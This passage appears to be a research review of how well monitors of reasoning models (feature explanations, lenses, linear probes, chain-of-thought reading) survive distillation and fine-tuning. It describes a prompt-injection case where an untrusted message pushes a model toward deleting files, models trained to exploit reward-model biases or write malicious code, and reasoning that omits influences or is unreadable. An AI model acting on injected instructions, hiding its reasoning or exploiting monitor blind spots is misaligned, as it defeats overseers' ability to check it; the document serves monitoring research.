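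DeepSeek's students could have a larger mismatch than Olmo, because distillation changed the Qwen student's weights far more than DPO or reinforcement learning changed the weights of other models. Dalton's test could be applied directly to Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Fitting a lens on each model and decoding both models' states with both output layers would show whether the student is harder to read in general or only with its base's lens.

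## Consequences for monitoring reasoning models

People who monitor a reasoning model want to know what it is about to do and why. They can explain its token scores through features, read its middle layers with a lens, train linear probes on its hidden states, or read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). If the output layer became harder to decompose, some of these methods would be affected more than others.

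| Monitor | What it reads | Multiplies by the output layer | Needs a dictionary of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature explanation | State passed to the output layer | Yes | Yes |
| Lens | Intermediate hidden state | Yes | No |
| Linear probe | Hidden state at a chosen layer | No | No |
| Chain-of-thought reader | The model's text | No | No |

If a dictionary reconstructs the output rows poorly, only the feature explanations get worse, because a lens uses the exact rows and so does the model when it generates text. Lens readings would get worse for a different reason, if training moved the middle layers' states out of alignment with the output layer.

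The distilled students' lower top-1 agreement is a reason to test whether probes trained on the base model still work, but it isn't evidence that they fail. The probes would work as well as before if distillation changed only the output rows, but they could fail if it changed the hidden states. The published gap doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### An error budget for explaining an action

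The margin between two actions equals the features' contributions plus the residual, so the residual shows how much of the margin the explanation gets wrong. He and colleagues published these margins for Qwen3.5-2B:

| Comparison | Exact margin | Rebuilt from features | Residual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ask" over "run" | +4.13 | +4.57 | −0.45 | 11% |
| "summarize" over "delete" | −4.00 | −4.12 | +0.12 | 3% |
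| "ignore" over "delete" | −2.12 | −0.91 | −1.21 | 57% |

The first prompt describes an ambiguous request that might modify files. The features overstate how far "ask" leads "run", but the residual would have to be about ten times as large to put "run" ahead.

The other two prompts contain an untrusted message telling the model to delete files. In the second comparison, the model makes "delete" about 55 times as likely as "summarize", even though the prompt says to follow the trusted task. The three strongest deletion features contribute 6.24 logits in favour of "delete", and the top three for summaries and communication contribute 2.82 against it. The residual of 0.12 is too small to change this explanation.

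In the third comparison, the features account for only 43 per cent of the margin by which "delete" outscores the other word. A researcher can still get the exact margin from the original output layer, but can't explain most of it. The margin is also weak evidence that the model would delete anything, because the prompt ends "The untrusted instruction should be", where "ignored" would fit better than either word.

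An explanation is therefore trustworthy when the residual is small compared with both the margin and the contributions of the features named in the explanation. Even then, it shows only why one word scored higher than another, not whether the model would carry out the action.

The type of prompt makes a large difference. For Qwen3.5-2B, coverage was 100 per cent on 50 comparisons from ContractNLI, a contract-reading test, but 60 per cent on 50 from SecurityEval, which tests for insecure code. The median error was 5 per cent on the contract prompts and 39 per cent on the security prompts, and on six of the security prompts the rebuilt layer favoured the wrong side. The 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which is too small to explain the difference. Closer margins between the two sides on the security prompts might explain it.

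Choices between actions are also harder to rebuild than most scores. Across the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models, rebuilt comparisons of a suitable action with a plausible wrong one had the right sign in 91 per cent of cases and a median error of 28 per cent. For comparisons of the top token with the average of the vocabulary, the figures were 100 per cent and 2 per cent. A dictionary can therefore explain the choices that matter for safety monitoring less well than its average score suggests.

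The median error on a broader set of margins was 13 to 15 per cent for the two distilled students, about twice the 7 to 9 per cent for Qwen3.5 and Ministral. On a margin of 4 logits, that is an error of roughly 0.6 logits instead of 0.35. Most explanations of clear preferences would still hold, but more explanations of close ones would fail.

### Do probes fitted on a base model still work?

The most direct evidence covers both distilled students. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to DeepSeek's distilled versions. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones that use the same alarming words. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher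 than a random safe one:

| Base model | Base probe on base | Base probe on student | Student's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column is the angle by which distillation rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

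A rotation of this size reduces accuracy only slightly. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two spherical clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between them. For the Llama student, that is 82 per cent, which would lower the AUC from 0.930 to 0.886. The base probe did slightly better than this, and in all four students it kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

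AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when all the scores shift. On a second set of prompts, the base probes at their default threshold flagged 29 to 42 per cent of requests that sound harmful but aren't. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent. An auditor could therefore reuse a base probe on a distilled model but would need to set a new threshold.

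Tsatsos also looked at checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning from the same base models. Their hidden states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. A probe trained on the base model should therefore work almost unchanged on those checkpoints, although longer training could move the hidden states further from the base model's.

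Other kinds of fine-tuning have degraded probes more often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two instruction-tuned models and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. The probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of cases, and in 54 per cent when the model was also quantised. In about 14 per cent of cases, AUC ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

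The results depended heavily on the task. Across all updates, including quantisation alone, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8 per cent for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the probes may have transferred well to distilled models partly because the task was easy. A probe for deception or personal information could do worse on the same models.

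The failures could usually be repaired. Retraining the probes recovered a median 98 per cent of the lost AUC, so the information was still in the hidden states but in a different direction. Duan also repaired probes without new labels, by running both versions of the model on the same prompts and fitting a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70.

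### Lenses and steering directions

Changing only the text used to fit a lens can change its reading of the same hidden state, as He and colleagues showed. A difference between two checkpoints' readings may therefore come from the lenses instead of the models.

This matters for comparing a model before and after training, which is a promising use of lenses. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a model trained to exploit biases in its reward model, in which the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another model, disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Such words are better evidence if they also appear with lenses fitted on other texts.

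A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a steering direction from Llama-3.1-8B works in the student model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran both models on the student's reasoning traces and averaged each model's layer-10 states from about 8 to 13 tokens before the student changed its approach. They then subtracted each model's overall average to get its direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.74.

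Adding the base model's direction to the student's states made the student write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as effectively as adding the student's own direction. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. A direction could therefore appear harmless in a safety test on the base model even though it controls behaviour in the student.

The same direction also shows a limit of monitors that use the output layer. Multiplying the direction by that layer did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so a lens would not identify it as a backtracking direction. A better dictionary would not help, because the direction acts through later layers. It also worked poorly as a probe, since it was active in much of the text whether or not the student was about to backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

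*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that directions taken from the distilled models themselves can also change how often those models backtrack and how much uncertainty they express.

### Is the written reasoning more faithful after training?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Findings differ on whether reasoning training improves faithfulness, largely because the studies test different things.

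Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges cues that influence their answers. They added a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. A second model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model.

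The advantage depends on the cue. R1 acknowledged a long argument for one answer 34 per cent of the time, and a black square marking the suggested option 25 per cent. When it changed its answer because the user had asked "Are you sure?", it almost never acknowledged this. Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary chat models do worse because their training rewards responses that people like. When they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to the ones that left out the cue. R1's training mainly rewarded correct answers, so it did less to encourage hiding an influence.

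*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) reported a less favourable result. Its test plants a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning. The model passes if the argument changes its reasoning or answer and the model never changes position without explaining why. Adding RLVR to supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent for MiMo-7B and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B. The two distilled students, which had only supervised training, passed 61.4 and 58.5 per cent of the time.

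In most failures, the model changed its position without explaining why. A response counts as unfaithful if the model notices the planted error and gives the right answer without mentioning the error. RLVR rewards the right answer whether or not the model explains the correction, so it could make such cases more common without making the model ignore its reasoning.

A third test removes one sentence of the written reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report that on GSM8K, removing a sentence changed the answer in 91 to 93 per cent of cases for two R1 models and 88 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. However, their R1 models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the sizes of DeepSeek's largest distilled students,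 which had no reinforcement learning of their own. If these are the same models, the result suggests that students can learn to depend on their written reasoning by imitating a teacher.

Dependence on written steps can also be a sign that a model is weak. Models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters averaged 55 per cent on the same test, far above DeepSeek-V3.2. A strong model may be able to recompute a missing step without writing it out, which lowers its score even if it used the written step the first time.

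A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other two. Suppose it adds 47 and 38 by writing that 7 + 8 is 15, carrying the 1, and answering 85. If deleting the carry changes its answer to 75, that step was necessary, and the model passes the deletion test. If someone changes the first step to say that 7 + 8 is 14 and the model still answers 85 without comment, it fails the planted-error test. If being told that a professor thinks the answer is 75 makes the model answer 75, and it doesn't mention the professor, it fails the cue test.

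The Olmo-3-7B family shows the same split. Its pass rate fell after RLVR in *RFEval*, but Dalton found that it relied more on what it had written. Preventing later tokens from attending to one written step changed the predictions for the next step by an average of 0.75 nats after supervised fine-tuning and 1.42 after RLVR. Earlier checkpoints also gave more correct answers when given reasoning written by the RLVR version. But most of the increase in reliance was already present after DPO (1.32 nats), without a comparable gain in accuracy.

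For a monitor looking for hidden motives, the cue test is the most relevant of the three. A model can depend on every sentence of its written arithmetic and still leave out why it chose one action over another. Reasoning training seems to make these omissions less common, but R1 still left out the professor's influence in 41 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues' lens readings also suggest that distilled models sometimes keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Fang and Marks's cipher model shows that the reasoning text may be unreadable.

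### Checks before relying on a monitor

The safest course is to refit or at least retest every instrument on each new checkpoint. Retraining a probe takes little labelled data; Tsatsos used only 450 prompts. If refitting isn't practical, keeping the base model makes it possible to repair the probes without labels and compare the two output layers.

Every feature explanation should give the exact margin and the residual alongside the named features. A display of only the deletion features for "ignore" and "delete" would look as convincing as the one for "summarize" and "delete", even though the first explains less than half of the margin.

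The test data should include the model's own reasoning traces, because most of the probe results above come from prompts, before the model had written anything. In a small comparison of 12 cases, Duan found that fine-tuning lowered AUC by 0.08 for probes on responses and 0.03 for probes on prompts. Lenses should be tested on reasoning traces too. He and colleagues propose varying how often the fitting text discusses oversight and checking whether this changes the lens's account of the same choice from the same hidden states.

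An additional method that doesn't use the output layer can catch errors that a lens and a feature explanation share. Probes are the obvious choice, and some work on new tasks without retraining. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe trained on R1's hidden states for general-knowledge questions reached 67.8 per cent accuracy on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

Agreement with a probe still doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Dalton's probes could decode carried digits from Olmo's hidden states, but replacing those states with ones from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs. To show that a feature caused an action, a researcher has to change the feature and rerun the model.

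### When a modest loss of fidelity matters

A monitor's operator could reasonably argue that the distilled students' weaker dictionaries hardly matter. Probes for harmful requests still work on the students, their reasoning is usually readable, and their exact token scores are always available. Even the rebuilt output layers gave the right sign for 92 to 93 per cent of the students' held-out margins. For a known hazard with labelled examples, a probe also takes fewer resources and is easier to test than a feature explanation.

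This argument is strong for routine filtering, but probes and text both have weaknesses. On XSTest, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 AUC higher than a classifier that used only the prompt's text. On the second set of prompts, the Llama-3.1-8B probe scored only 0.03 higher, so it added little to the text classifier.

A probe also detects only what someone trained it to detect. When a model prefers "delete" and its written reasoning doesn't explain why, a harmfulness probe can flag the preference but can't show whether it came from the untrusted message, the word's usual associations or something nobody had thought to test. A feature explanation can narrow down the cause, but a large residual would deprive investigators of that help when the other monitors are least informative.
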